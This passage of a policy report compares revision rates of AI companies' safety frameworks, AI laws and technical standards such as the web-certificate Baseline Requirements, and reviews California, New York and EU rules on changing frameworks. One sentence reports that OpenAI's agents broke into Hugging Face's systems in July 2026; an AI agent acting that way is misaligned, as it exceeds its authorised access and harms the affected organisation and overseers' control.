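- **7 and 9 May 2026:** The bill passed the Senate and then the House.
- **14 May 2026:** Governor Jared Polis signed it, with a start date of 1 January 2027.

Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI Act by about five months in August 2025, then rewrote it in May 2026. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the rewrite removed the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, narrowed developers' liability, and changed the rules on which systems the law covers. It also required the state to write detailed regulations, which had been optional. The remaining requirements cover transparency, documentation and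 consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

This report counts Colorado's 2026 law as a second amendment because the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes the bill as repealing and reenacting the same part of the state's consumer protection law. If the 2026 law is treated as a new statute instead, Colorado amended the old one only once. Under either count, the 2024 rules never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

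xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged the 2024 act on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice supported the challenge. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that on 27 April 2026, before the legislature intervened, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act. A count of amendments would not include this order because it left the act's text unchanged. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the act's replacement.

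The replacement took 13 days from introduction to signature, so a legislature can act about as fast as a company when it has a deadline and enough votes. Normally it has to wait for both, and this bill's speed is weak evidence of how long it would take to correct a flaw that attracted less attention.

Colorado made its first amendments after about 15 months and the EU after about 24, both within the period when Brenner and Fazekas found amendment most likely. Early amendment is therefore fairly ordinary, at least by the standards of the four countries in that study. A duty may also be easier to amend before it applies, when companies have spent less on compliance and officials have not yet built routines around it. If so, these cases do not show whether rules become locked in after years of use.

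### New York and California

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that they would pass in the next session, a common practice in New York known as a chapter amendment. The amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53. They became law in spring 2026, well before the act's main duties begin on 1 January 2027.

The governor and legislators had already agreed on the main changes when she signed the act, so the second text completed their original deal. A raw count would include it as a revision within months of enactment, but it is a poor guide to how quickly New York would respond to new evidence.

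Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its amendment history since then is unverified, so the table does not list zero amendments for it.

| Law | Enacted | Amended | Kind of amendment | Did the amended duties already apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026, in force 27 July | Postponement and substance | No for the high-risk duties |
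| Colorado's AI Act | 17 May 2024 | August 2025 | Postponement | No |
| Colorado's AI Act | 17 May 2024 | 14 May 2026 | Rewrite, with a later start date | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Spring 2026 | Substance, largely agreed before signature | No |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Unverified | – | – |

Excluding the pure postponement and the prearranged changes in New York leaves two amendments, the Digital Omnibus and Colorado's rewrite. Legislators made each about two years after enacting the original law, without any experience of enforcing its high-risk duties. By contrast, developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026, so an amendment to it now could respond to how its rules have worked in practice.

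## How often technical standards and industry codes are revised

Most standards bodies revise a document once every few years, but the members of one industry forum change their shared rules about nine times a year. A company that breaks those rules can lose its business.

### How ISO decides whether to revise

ISO requires the committee responsible for a standard to review it at least once every five years. National members have 20 weeks to vote on whether to confirm the standard without changes, revise it, or withdraw it.

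The five-year limit applies to the review, so a standard's text can stay the same for much longer. The fifth edition of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, dates from 2015. After discussing the standard and surveying users, the committee reviewing it found no need for a revision, according to Security World Market. The committee later decided to revise it and planned to publish the new edition in 2026, about 11 years after the previous one.

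A committee that opens a revision normally chooses a target of 18, 24 or 36 months. If someone finds a flaw just after a review, and the committee waits five years for the next review and then takes 36 months to revise the standard, the flaw remains for eight years. The committee may start earlier, but only if enough members want to do the work.

Confirming a standard does not add to its version count, but ISO publishes the year of the latest confirmation. OpenAI does not have to publish the results of its yearly reviews.

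### Five standards and a building code

The table gives the mean interval between versions, calculated the same way as for the companies' frameworks. The NIST and ISO/IEC histories run to the end of 2025. The building code's dates are the years printed on its editions.

| Document | First version | Later versions | Mean interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | February 2014 | April 2018, February 2024 | 60 |
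| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | None | – |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | October 2005 | October 2013, October 2022, February 2024 | 73 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) | December 2023 | None | – |
| PCI DSS (payment-card security) | December 2004 | Ten, the latest in June 2024 | 23 |
| International Building Code | 2000 | Eight, from 2003 to 2024 | 36 |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, wrote both of its frameworks as voluntary guidance. It made modest changes to the cybersecurity framework in 2018. The 2024 revision would count as a rewrite because it added governance as a core function and widened the intended audience from critical infrastructure to organisations of every kind.

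NIST published its AI framework eight months before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By the end of 2025, Anthropic had issued three new versions of its policy, while NIST had left its framework unchanged and planned a formal review by 2028. NIST published a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024, but this report counts companion documents separately.

The mean interval between revisions of ISO/IEC 27001 depends on whether one very small amendment is counted. In February 2024, ISO added two short statements about climate change to about 30 management standards at once, including this one. Without that amendment, the mean interval is 102 months.

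The International Building Code is revised on a fixed three-year cycle. Anyone can propose a change, and public officials cast the final votes. A proposal that misses the deadline has to wait for the next edition. The code has legal force only where a state or city adopts it, and many places enforce an edition that is several years old and has since been replaced.

### Payment-card security

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets rules for businesses that handle card data. The PCI Security Standards Council maintains the standard. Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview* describes the council as a body of card companies such as Visa and Mastercard.

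| Version | Date | Months since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2004 | – |
| 1.1 | September 2006 | 21 |
| 1.2 | October 2008 | 25 |
| 1.2.1 | July 2009 | 9 |
| 2.0 | October 2010 | 15 |
| 3.0 | November 2013 | 37 |
| 3.1 | April 2015 | 17 |
| 3.2 | April 2016 | 12 |
| 3.2.1 | May 2018 | 25 |
| 4.0 | March 2022 | 46 |
| 4.0.1 | June 2024 | 27 |

Sources give different dates for some versions. ControlCase's *PCI DSS v4.0* dates version 1.0 to December 2004, O'Reilly's *PCI DSS* dates it to January 2005, and PCI SSC's *Celebrating 20 Years* dates the first release to September 2006. Starting in September 2006 would raise the mean interval from 23.4 months to 23.7. PCI SSC also dates version 3.1 to June 2015, two months later than the other two sources, but this does not affect the mean.

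ControlCase's list of PCI DSS versions omits 1.2.1 and 3.2, which raises the mean time between versions, up to version 4.0, from 23 months to 30. Verizon calls version 4.0 the tenth edition, which agrees with the full list.

According to O'Reilly, the council introduced a three-year cycle with version 2.0. It released version 3.0 almost on schedule, then issued 3.1 after only 17 months because researchers had found a serious weakness in SSL, an old encryption protocol that many shops still used. The council gave businesses until June 2016 to stop relying on SSL, and later extended the deadline by two years. Despite the planned three-year cycle, the next major version, 4.0, came more than eight years after 3.0.

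Businesses also had up to three years to adapt to PCI DSS 4.0. PCI SSC's *Securing the Future of Payments* (2022) announced the new version, which the council published on 31 March 2022. Tenable reports that the previous version remained valid for two more years and that the last of the new requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025. During that period the council issued version 4.0.1, which corrected errors and clarified wording but, according to PCI SSC, did not add or remove any requirements. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that the council asked for comments on 4.0.1 between 3 June and 20 July 2026, and still listed that version as current in September.

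### The rules for web certificates

A browser uses a certificate to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. The certificate is an electronic document that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these documents. If an authority gives a certificate to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate the bank.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation of certificate authorities and makers of browsers and similar software, writes the rules for certificates, called the Baseline Requirements. CA/Browser Forum (2011) described the first edition as the first international baseline standard for certificate authorities. The members adopted it on 22 November 2011, and it took effect on 1 July 2012.

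The version history in the CA/Browser Forum (2026) edition runs to version 2.2.9, which took effect on 6 August 2026. It contains 110 version numbers, so the members had reissued the document 109 times. Between the first and latest adoption dates, they adopted a new version every 49 days on average. This calculation uses adoption dates because the effective dates are sometimes out of order. For example, versions 1.0.2 and 1.0.3 took effect in June 2012, before version 1.0.0 did.

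The members adopted 14 new versions in 2017, but only four in 2019 and four in 2023. They issued another on 7 September 2026, two days after the end of the patent review announced in the CA/Browser Forum's *SC100* (2026). In all, 30 new versions took effect between 19 September 2023, when Anthropic's first RSP took effect, and 4 December 2026, or 9.3 a year. The count may be slightly low, since a release in the last weeks of the period could be missing.

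Most of these revisions are small. The document is more than 160 pages long, and a typical new version changes one rule, such as how an authority checks who controls a website. *What are the Baseline Requirements?*, a page by the certificate authority Sectigo, says that only a few ballots each year significantly change how authorities work. It attributes the frequent changes mainly to vague passages in earlier texts. On 19 September 2017, for instance, the members adopted new methods for checking control of a website, and on 4 October they adopted a correction to those methods.

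The version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. Version 1.4.0 removed a single requirement and got its round number because it followed 1.3.9. The clearest candidates for rewrites are version 1.3.0, which reorganised the whole document in 2015, and version 2.0.0, which updated the detailed specifications for certificates in 2023.

### A ballot from start to finish

A member proposes a change and needs two other members to endorse it, a rule that was already in the bylaws of the CA/Browser Forum (2012). In August 2026 an employee of Google's certificate authority proposed to make one technical field in certificates recommended instead of compulsory. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC104* (2026) records the timetable:

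| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 20–27 August | 7 days |
| Vote | 27 August–3 September | 7 days |
| Review for patent claims | 3 September–3 October | 30 days |

The whole procedure was due to take 44 days. All 21 certificate authorities and all five software makers that voted (Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. To pass, a ballot needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by software makers, so neither group can change the rules without the other. More than half of the active members must also take part.

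The vote stops some proposals. In July 2026 the CA/Browser Forum's *Server Certificate Working Group Ballots* listed 36 recent ballots as passed, five as failed and five as cancelled. Some of these ballots concerned companion documents or membership and did not change the Baseline Requirements.

A standard that is revised often can still give people long notice. In April 2025 the members adopted a new version that set deadlines almost four years ahead for shortening the maximum life of a certificate, which limits how long an outdated or stolen one stays useful. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Some old technology has taken even longer to remove. The members first voted in 2014 to phase out SHA-1, a weak method of protecting certificates against forgery, and the deadline for ending its last permitted uses is September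 2026.

### How browser makers enforce the rules

The Forum has no power to punish anyone. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* states that the rules become mandatory only when software makers adopt and enforce them. Each browser maker keeps or relies on a list of trusted authorities, and SwissSign, another certificate authority, explains that authorities must meet the requirements to stay on those lists. Independent auditors check their compliance. If browsers stopped trusting an authority, visitors to its customers' websites would see security warnings, so it would have little left to sell.

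Entrust, a large American authority, lost that trust in 2024. In March it disclosed that it had issued more than 20,000 certificates without a link required by the Forum's companion rules for "extended validation" certificates. The omission posed little direct danger to users, but the rules also required authorities to revoke such faulty certificates within five days. Entrust at first refused, arguing that this would disrupt its customers.

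Other incidents emerged, and on 27 June Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later that year. It cited a pattern of failures over several years and Entrust's broken promises to improve. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, soon made a similar decision. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, which gave Entrust's customers time to switch. In 2025 Sectigo took over Entrust's business in public web certificates.

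Part of the confusion came from the pace of revision. In version 2.0.0 of the Baseline Requirements, the members had begun to discourage the kind of link Entrust left out, while the companion document still required it. The members have since aligned the two documents, but Google and Mozilla did not accept the changing text as an excuse for ignoring the revocation deadline.

Browser makers can also set stricter limits than the shared rules. In 2019 a ballot to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months failed, mainly because many certificate authorities opposed it. A few months later, Apple announced that its products would reject certificates issued from September 2020 onward if they were valid for more than 398 days. Other browser makers followed, and the Forum then added the limit to the Baseline Requirements. In this case, the authorities' vote protected them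 less than the formal rules suggest.

### Which features go with speed

The certificate rules change quickly partly because few organisations have to agree. Only 26 voted on the August ballot. The discussion and voting periods are short and fixed in length, and members can change one clause without reopening the rest of the text. ISO's members usually revise a whole standard at once, which gives them a reason to save up small corrections.

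Having few members does not guarantee that a standards body will revise its rules often. A handful of card companies founded the PCI council, yet it has issued a new version of its card standard only about every two years, probably partly because so many businesses have to adapt. The certificate rules apply directly to a limited number of specialist companies, which can often comply by changing their software, whereas the card standard affects shops and service providers of every size worldwide. AI safety frameworks are closer to the certificate rules in this respect, because each framework applies to one company, which can change it without waiting for thousands of others.

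Fixed cycles make revisions regular but don't make them fast. The building code gets a new edition every three years even if little has changed. Google DeepMind has set itself a similar yearly deadline. A fixed cycle can also delay an urgent correction unless changes are allowed between editions, like the one the PCI council made over SSL.

### Which features go with enforcement

| Document | Who approves changes | What can happen to those who ignore it |
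|---|---|---|
| NIST frameworks | NIST, after public comment | Usually nothing, unless a contract or law requires their use |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | National standards institutes, by vote | Loss of certification, and of customers who demand it |
| PCI DSS | The PCI council | Fines, higher fees or the loss of card payments |
| International Building Code | Public officials, followed by each state or city | Refusal of a permit or an order to stop work |
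| Baseline Requirements | Certificate authorities and software makers, by vote | Browsers stop trusting the company's certificates |

In this small set, more frequent revision does not go with weaker enforcement. NIST's frameworks are among the slowest to change and the easiest to ignore, while the Baseline Requirements for certificates change fastest and carry one of the harshest penalties. Six documents chosen for their variety cannot establish a general relationship, but the Baseline Requirements show that a text revised several times a year can be binding.

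The enforced documents all let someone other than the regulated company penalize it. A merchant cannot waive the card companies' rules, and Entrust could not make Chrome trust its certificates. Penalties also work better when the enforcer can detect a breach. Certificate authorities must undergo regular audits, and browser makers expect them to explain their mistakes in public, so outsiders could follow Entrust's case.

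The certificate rules differ most clearly from the companies' AI frameworks in who decides whether to relax a requirement. The August ballot made a compulsory field optional only after the software makers, who rely on certificates and can refuse them, voted for it. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its security standard in May 2025 without a vote by anyone outside the company.

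## Comparing the rates on equal terms

The table lists the main revision rates from highest to lowest. The counts for the companies' frameworks, the AI laws and the web-certificate rules run to 4 December 2026. The payment-card count runs to September 2026, and the rest run to the end of 2025. Each law's period starts at enactment, because Colorado's original act never took effect.

| Document | Years counted | Revisions | Per year | Revisions in first three years | Rewrites per year |
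|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Requirements (web certificates) | 15.0 | 110 | 7.3 | About 20 | 0.1 |
| Anthropic's RSP | 3.2 | 8 | 2.5 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 so far | 0 |
| Colorado's AI Act | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 so far | 0.4 |
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | 21.8 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| EU AI Act | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 so far | 0 |
| OpenAI's framework | 3.0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 so far | 0.3 |
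| International Building Code | 26 | 8 | 0.3 | 1 | – |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | 11.9 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 20.2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 so far | 0 |

In the last column, whole-numbered versions of the card standard and new editions of ISO/IEC 27001 count as rewrites. New York's RAISE Act is too recent to include.

Before any correction, Anthropic has revised its policy about six times as often as the EU has amended the AI Act, and about a third as often as the certificate authorities and browser makers have revised their rules. OpenAI's rate is lower than the EU's.

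### Correcting for age

Comparing the documents over their first three years does not support the idea that the companies' frameworks are revised more often only because new documents need more repairs. Over that period, Anthropic's rate rises slightly, to 2.7 revisions a year, while the payment-card standard's rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the rates for the NIST and ISO/IEC documents fall to zero. Most of the laws that Brenner and Fazekas followed also went unmodified.

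Age matters more in comparisons among the newest documents. Google DeepMind's framework and Colorado's AI Act both date from 17 May 2024, so both were 931 days old on 4 December 2026. At that age, the RSP had been reissued five times, not eight, a rate of 2.0 a year. Google DeepMind had reissued its framework three times, Colorado's legislature had amended its act twice, and OpenAI had issued one new version of its framework. The EU AI Act, 27 days younger, had been amended once.

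### Correcting for size

A new version can change one footnote or most of a document, so the number of changed clauses is a useful second measure. An exact count needs a redline, a copy that marks every addition and deletion. As of May 2026, Anthropic's version list offered redlines for four of the seven reissues, but not for either rewrite. Counting the entries in a document's own change log is a rougher substitute.

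Excluding fixes to wording and typos, Anthropic lists 27 changes across seven of its eight reissues, or 8.4 a year, and gives no list for the other, version 3.0. OpenAI lists 12 changes in its single reissue, or 4.1 a year. Anthropic's rate is therefore about twice OpenAI's, or three times if version 3.0 contained as many changes as version 2.0, compared with more than seven times when counting reissues. Commentators found eight to eleven changes in the EU's Digital Omnibus, or 3.2 to 4.4 a year, which is close to OpenAI's rate. New versions of the certificate rules typically change one rule each, so their recent rate of about nine versions a year is close to Anthropic's rate of changes.

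The rates differ again when divided by document length. Version 3.4 of the RSP has 21 pages, the certificate rules more than 160, and the AI Act 144 in the EU's Official Journal. That makes one listed change a year for every 2.5 pages of the RSP, every 17 pages of the certificate rules and every 32 to 45 pages of the AI Act. Page formats differ, and each author decides which changes to list, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

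### Correcting for substance

If only rewrites count, every document's revision rate is below one a year. The rate for the certificate rules falls the most, from 7.3 to 0.1 a year, and the rate for Anthropic's framework falls from 2.5 to 0.6.

With so few rewrites, the time to the first one is more informative than the rate:

- **Anthropic:** 13 months
- **OpenAI:** 16 months
- **Colorado:** 24 months
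- **Certificate rules:** more than three years
- **Payment-card standard:** almost six years
- **ISO/IEC 27001:** eight years
- **NIST Cybersecurity Framework:** ten years

Google DeepMind has not rewritten its framework, unless version 3.1 counts as a rewrite, in which case it took 23 months. The time taken to rewrite a document is the clearest difference between the frameworks and the standards, and it does not depend on Anthropic's burst of small revisions in 2026. It does not distinguish companies from legislatures, however, because Colorado's legislature was nearly as quick.

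### Correcting for the pace of the technology

Companies release new models at different rates, so this comparison counts reissues per model generation instead of per year. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had reissued its policy three times over two whole-numbered generations (Claude 3 and 4), Google DeepMind had reissued its framework twice over two (Gemini 2 and 3), and OpenAI had reissued its framework once over one (GPT-5). That is 1.5 reissues per generation for Anthropic and 1 each for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so OpenAI no longer looks slow by this measure.

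The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI returned in 2026. Anthropic reissued its framework five times and released one new model generation, which raised its rate to 2.7 reissues per generation. OpenAI released Astra without a new framework, which lowered its rate to 0.5.

Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, and this count leaves out OpenAI's first reasoning models, which had a separate naming scheme. Anthropic uses generations as a unit in its threshold for AI research but does not define where one ends.

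The RSP's changelog suggests measuring time by growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), which does not depend on how revisions are named. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to reassess its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of other improvements. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the example in version 3.4, a fourfold increase would take about 7.6 months. At that pace, Anthropic has reissued the policy 1.6 times per fourfold increase, while a standard that ISO reviewed after five years would have gone through about eight such increases. Based on this illustrative growth rate, Anthropic's rate of revision looks modest for the technology the policy covers.

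### Correcting for layers: the RSP and the EU AI Act

Legislators put general duties in a statute and leave much of the detail to regulations, guidance and standards. Anthropic has kept most of its general commitments and their details in one document. It changed its main commitments in versions 2.0 and 3.0 and gave its trust new powers in version 3.2. A legislature would normally make changes like these in a statute. The other five reissues mainly adjusted definitions, thresholds and reporting rules. Excluding those five lowers Anthropic's rate from 2.5 revisions a year to 0.9.

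The correction can also go the other way, by adding the lower layers to the law. The European Commission issued at least six documents under the AI Act in 2025:

| Date in 2025 | Document |
|---|---|
| 4 February | Guidelines on prohibited practices |
| 6 February | Guidelines on what counts as an AI system |
| 7 March | Implementing regulation creating a panel of independent scientific experts |
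| 10 July | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted |
| 18 July | Guidelines on which developers of general-purpose models have duties |
| 24 July | Template for summarising a model's training data |

The Commission can also change some parts of the act, including the amount of training compute above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It does this by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. The Commission does not appear to have used this power by the end of 2025.

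From the AI Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024 to the end of 2025, the two sides compare as follows:

| Change | Anthropic | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions of the main text | 3 | 0 |
| New companion or lower-level documents | At least 1 | At least 6 |
| Total | At least 4 | At least 6 |

Anthropic's companion document is its legal compliance framework. With the lower layers included, the EU issued six new documents of rules and guidance, more than Anthropic did. Only three of the six (the code, the July guidelines and the regulation on the expert panel) mainly concern the most capable models, which are the RSP's subject. If only documents on that subject are counted, Anthropic issued four and the EU three. Both results are far from the raw comparison of three to zero.

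None of the six EU documents revised an earlier one, so none would count as a revision under the rule used for frameworks, which excludes first versions. But guidelines that explain a term serve the same purpose as the clarified definition in version 3.1 of the RSP, and a developer has to read the new text in both cases.

The EU also did much of its revising before adoption. The experts who wrote the code published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments, and issued the final version in July. Anthropic corrected version 3.0 five weeks after adopting it. Counting only adopted texts includes Anthropic's correction but omits the EU's drafts, which is enough to make Anthropic look more active.

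Anthropic moved well ahead of the EU in 2026, with 11 changes by 4 December compared with one amendment to the AI Act. It reissued the RSP five times, launched its Frontier Safety Roadmap, changed the Roadmap on four other dates and, according to its policy page, updated its procedure for employees to report breaches of the RSP. The EU figure is a minimum, because the Commission's lower-level documents from 2026 are unverified.

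Companies are now splitting their documents into layers too, as OpenAI did with its Frontier Governance Framework. A rule can become weaker when a company restates it in another document. In a list that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on using models inside the company.

### How much depends on Anthropic and on the choice of comparators

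Anthropic accounts for eight of the three companies' twelve reissues. Together, the companies averaged 1.4 revisions for each year that one of their frameworks was in force. Without Anthropic, the rate is 0.7, slightly below Colorado's. The claim that AI companies revise faster than legislatures therefore rests mostly on Anthropic's revisions.

The choice of comparators matters as much. Without the certificate rules, no law or standard in the table has a rate above 0.8, and readers could easily conclude that shared rules cannot change quickly. The AI laws are also unusual because legislators amended them before their main duties applied. Their rates are based on only one or two amendments each, so a second amendment to the AI Act would double its rate.

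The firmest result is that Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks much sooner than the standards bodies in the table rewrote their standards. Whether companies revise more often than lawmakers depends on which company and law one compares and how many layers one counts.

### Changed text and persisting design

Lock-in concerns a framework's design, which a company can leave unchanged while revising the text many times. Every version of all three frameworks has included capability thresholds tied to safeguards, assessment by the developer itself, and the developer's right to amend the framework.

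Anthropic still matches each threshold to a set of safeguards, but the link has been weaker since version 3.0, because a missing safeguard no longer always stops training or release. OpenAI has kept the link between thresholds and safeguards since the beta version of its framework.

Anthropic now requires a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. The review does not cover whether the outcomes were safe. In most cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

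The companies did drop other features, including Anthropic's fixed tests and unconditional commitment to pause, and OpenAI's persuasion category and "medium risk" limit on releases. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about OpenAI's changes and that some praised the clearer risk categories.

Self-assessment comes closest to lock-in, because it persists even though Anthropic describes a better arrangement. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that its safety recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether each case was adequate. One company cannot create such a system for the whole industry, and Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures even for outside reviews of its reports. But it could give an outside reviewer a veto over its own releases and has not. Self-assessment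 therefore persists partly by choice, and not because the text is hard to change.

The number of revisions is a poor predictor of whether a design changes, as Colorado illustrates. Its legislature passed two amendments, which first postponed and then replaced an approach built on impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Three companies reissued their frameworks twelve times in total but kept the three features the frameworks have in common. The EU has amended the AI Act once and also kept its basic design, which sets stricter duties for higher-risk uses.

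Copying some parts of a framework into law is riskier than copying others. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for AI research four times since introducing it, so a legislature that had copied the first definition would already have an outdated rule. The companies readily revise thresholds, but none has replaced self-assessment. Laws that require developers to write and apply their own frameworks also rely on self-assessment.

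## Laws that now govern how a framework may be revised

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and explain any material change. New York will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. In the EU, a developer that signs the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promises to keep its framework up to the state of the art. Under all three sets of rules, a company can still change its framework without prior outside approval.

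The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the RAISE Act amendments in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the safety and security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The EU penalties come from the AI Act, which the code helps developers comply with.

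| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner after warning signs |
| Notice of a change | Publication within 30 days, if the change is material | Publication within 30 days, if the change is material | Unredacted text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
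| Explanation | Published justification | Published justification | Changelog with reasons |
| Duty to follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required level of protection | None | None | At least the state of the art |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

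### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies these duties to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, outside assessment and updates to the framework, but the company decides what to promise on each.

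The yearly review can end without a new version, because the company has to update the framework only "as appropriate". The company must publish a justification only for a "material modification", a term the legislature left undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). The length of an edit would be a poor guide to whether it is material. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic amended one footnote and thereby stopped requiring protection against highly skilled employees acting alone.

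The 30 days run from the change, so a company could apply a weaker rule for weeks while the old one was still on its website. The statute does not specify which text the company must follow in the meantime. Anthropic's promise for its RSP is stricter, as it commits the company to publishing each version by the day it takes effect. SB 53 also lets a company redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

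A company that breaks its own framework or fails to publish a change risks a civil penalty that depends on the severity of the violation. The statute covers only companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Several violations would cost more, but the statute has no rule for counting them.

### New York's RAISE Act

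Governor Hochul signed New York's amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments copy California's rules on review, publication and adherence almost word for word. They also reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers dropped a third-party audit requirement from the bill.

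New York's Department of Financial Services will have a specialised office that can write rules under the act. The bill lists several requirements the office might add, including one for developers to send it their frameworks. The office could presumably also define "material modification", which New York's legislators left undefined too. It could make such rules without an amendment to the act.

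Both states also planned for their laws to be updated. From 2028, New York's office must publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the act. California's Department of Technology must give similar advice from 2027, but only on the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

### The EU code of practice

Signing the code is optional, and developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must update its framework as needed to keep it accurate and at least state of the art. Each update must include a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed.

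The signatory must also assess its framework every 12 months after it puts a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has undermined, or will undermine, the framework or the company's adherence to it. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of such grounds:

- The company will develop models in a materially different way, which could make a risk unacceptable.
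- A serious incident or near miss, involving its own models or similar ones, suggests that a risk is already unacceptable.
- The risk has changed, for example because safeguards have become less effective or a model has gained new abilities.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, arguably an incident of this kind. If so, OpenAI had to assess its EU framework without waiting for the yearly assessment, and other signatories with similar models may have had to do the same.

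In each assessment, the company considers whether the framework suits the way it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months. It also lists every departure from the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and plans a remedy if the departures could recur. Neither state requires such a list. Anthropic's review of its first year under the RSP, in which it admitted four lapses, was voluntary but resembles this part of the EU assessment.

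A company must send the AI Office the unredacted text of an update within five business days of confirming it. The company decides what counts as confirmation and describes the procedure in its framework. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. A company that departs from the code can avoid a penalty if it meets the AI Act's requirements by other adequate means.

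The chapter sets deadlines for companies to review their frameworks, but none for the EU to review the code. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revision of such codes "as appropriate", with no fixed interval. When the Commission published the code, the chapter's drafters urged it, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, to present an updating mechanism at the same time. This suggests that the code did not yet have one. Whether the Commission has since adopted one is unverified. The state-of-the-art duty partly makes up for the lack of a schedule, because its requirements for companies can become stricter without an amendment to the code.

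### Whether a developer may weaken its framework

California and New York allow a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification on time. The framework must still describe the developer's approach to all ten subjects, so the developer could raise every threshold but not delete the section on thresholds. The justification may be commercial, such as a rival's release. The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but they set no standard for how good the justification must be.

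The California Legislature appears to have deliberately let companies set their own thresholds. In its findings, it described its aim as "more transparency" and added that collective safety would depend partly on the care that developers take. A company can replace an outdated threshold without waiting for the Legislature to vote, but the state has no legal minimum to enforce if a company lowers its own.

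Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to end its unconditional commitment to pause illustrates the difference between the states and the EU. If all these rules had governed the document containing that commitment, California would have required Anthropic only to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic did publish its reasons. Under the EU code, the company would also have had to show that its framework was still state of the art and kept the systemic risks acceptable. The AI Office could have disagreed, but only after Anthropic had adopted the change.

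The EU standard leaves companies considerable discretion. A signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could try to loosen them. It may use a less advanced safeguard if that safeguard conclusively rules out the risk. According to a recital, alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently should count as advancing the state of the art. A company can therefore replace a test that has stopped working, as long as the change does not reduce protection. In the two states, it could also drop the test without replacing it.

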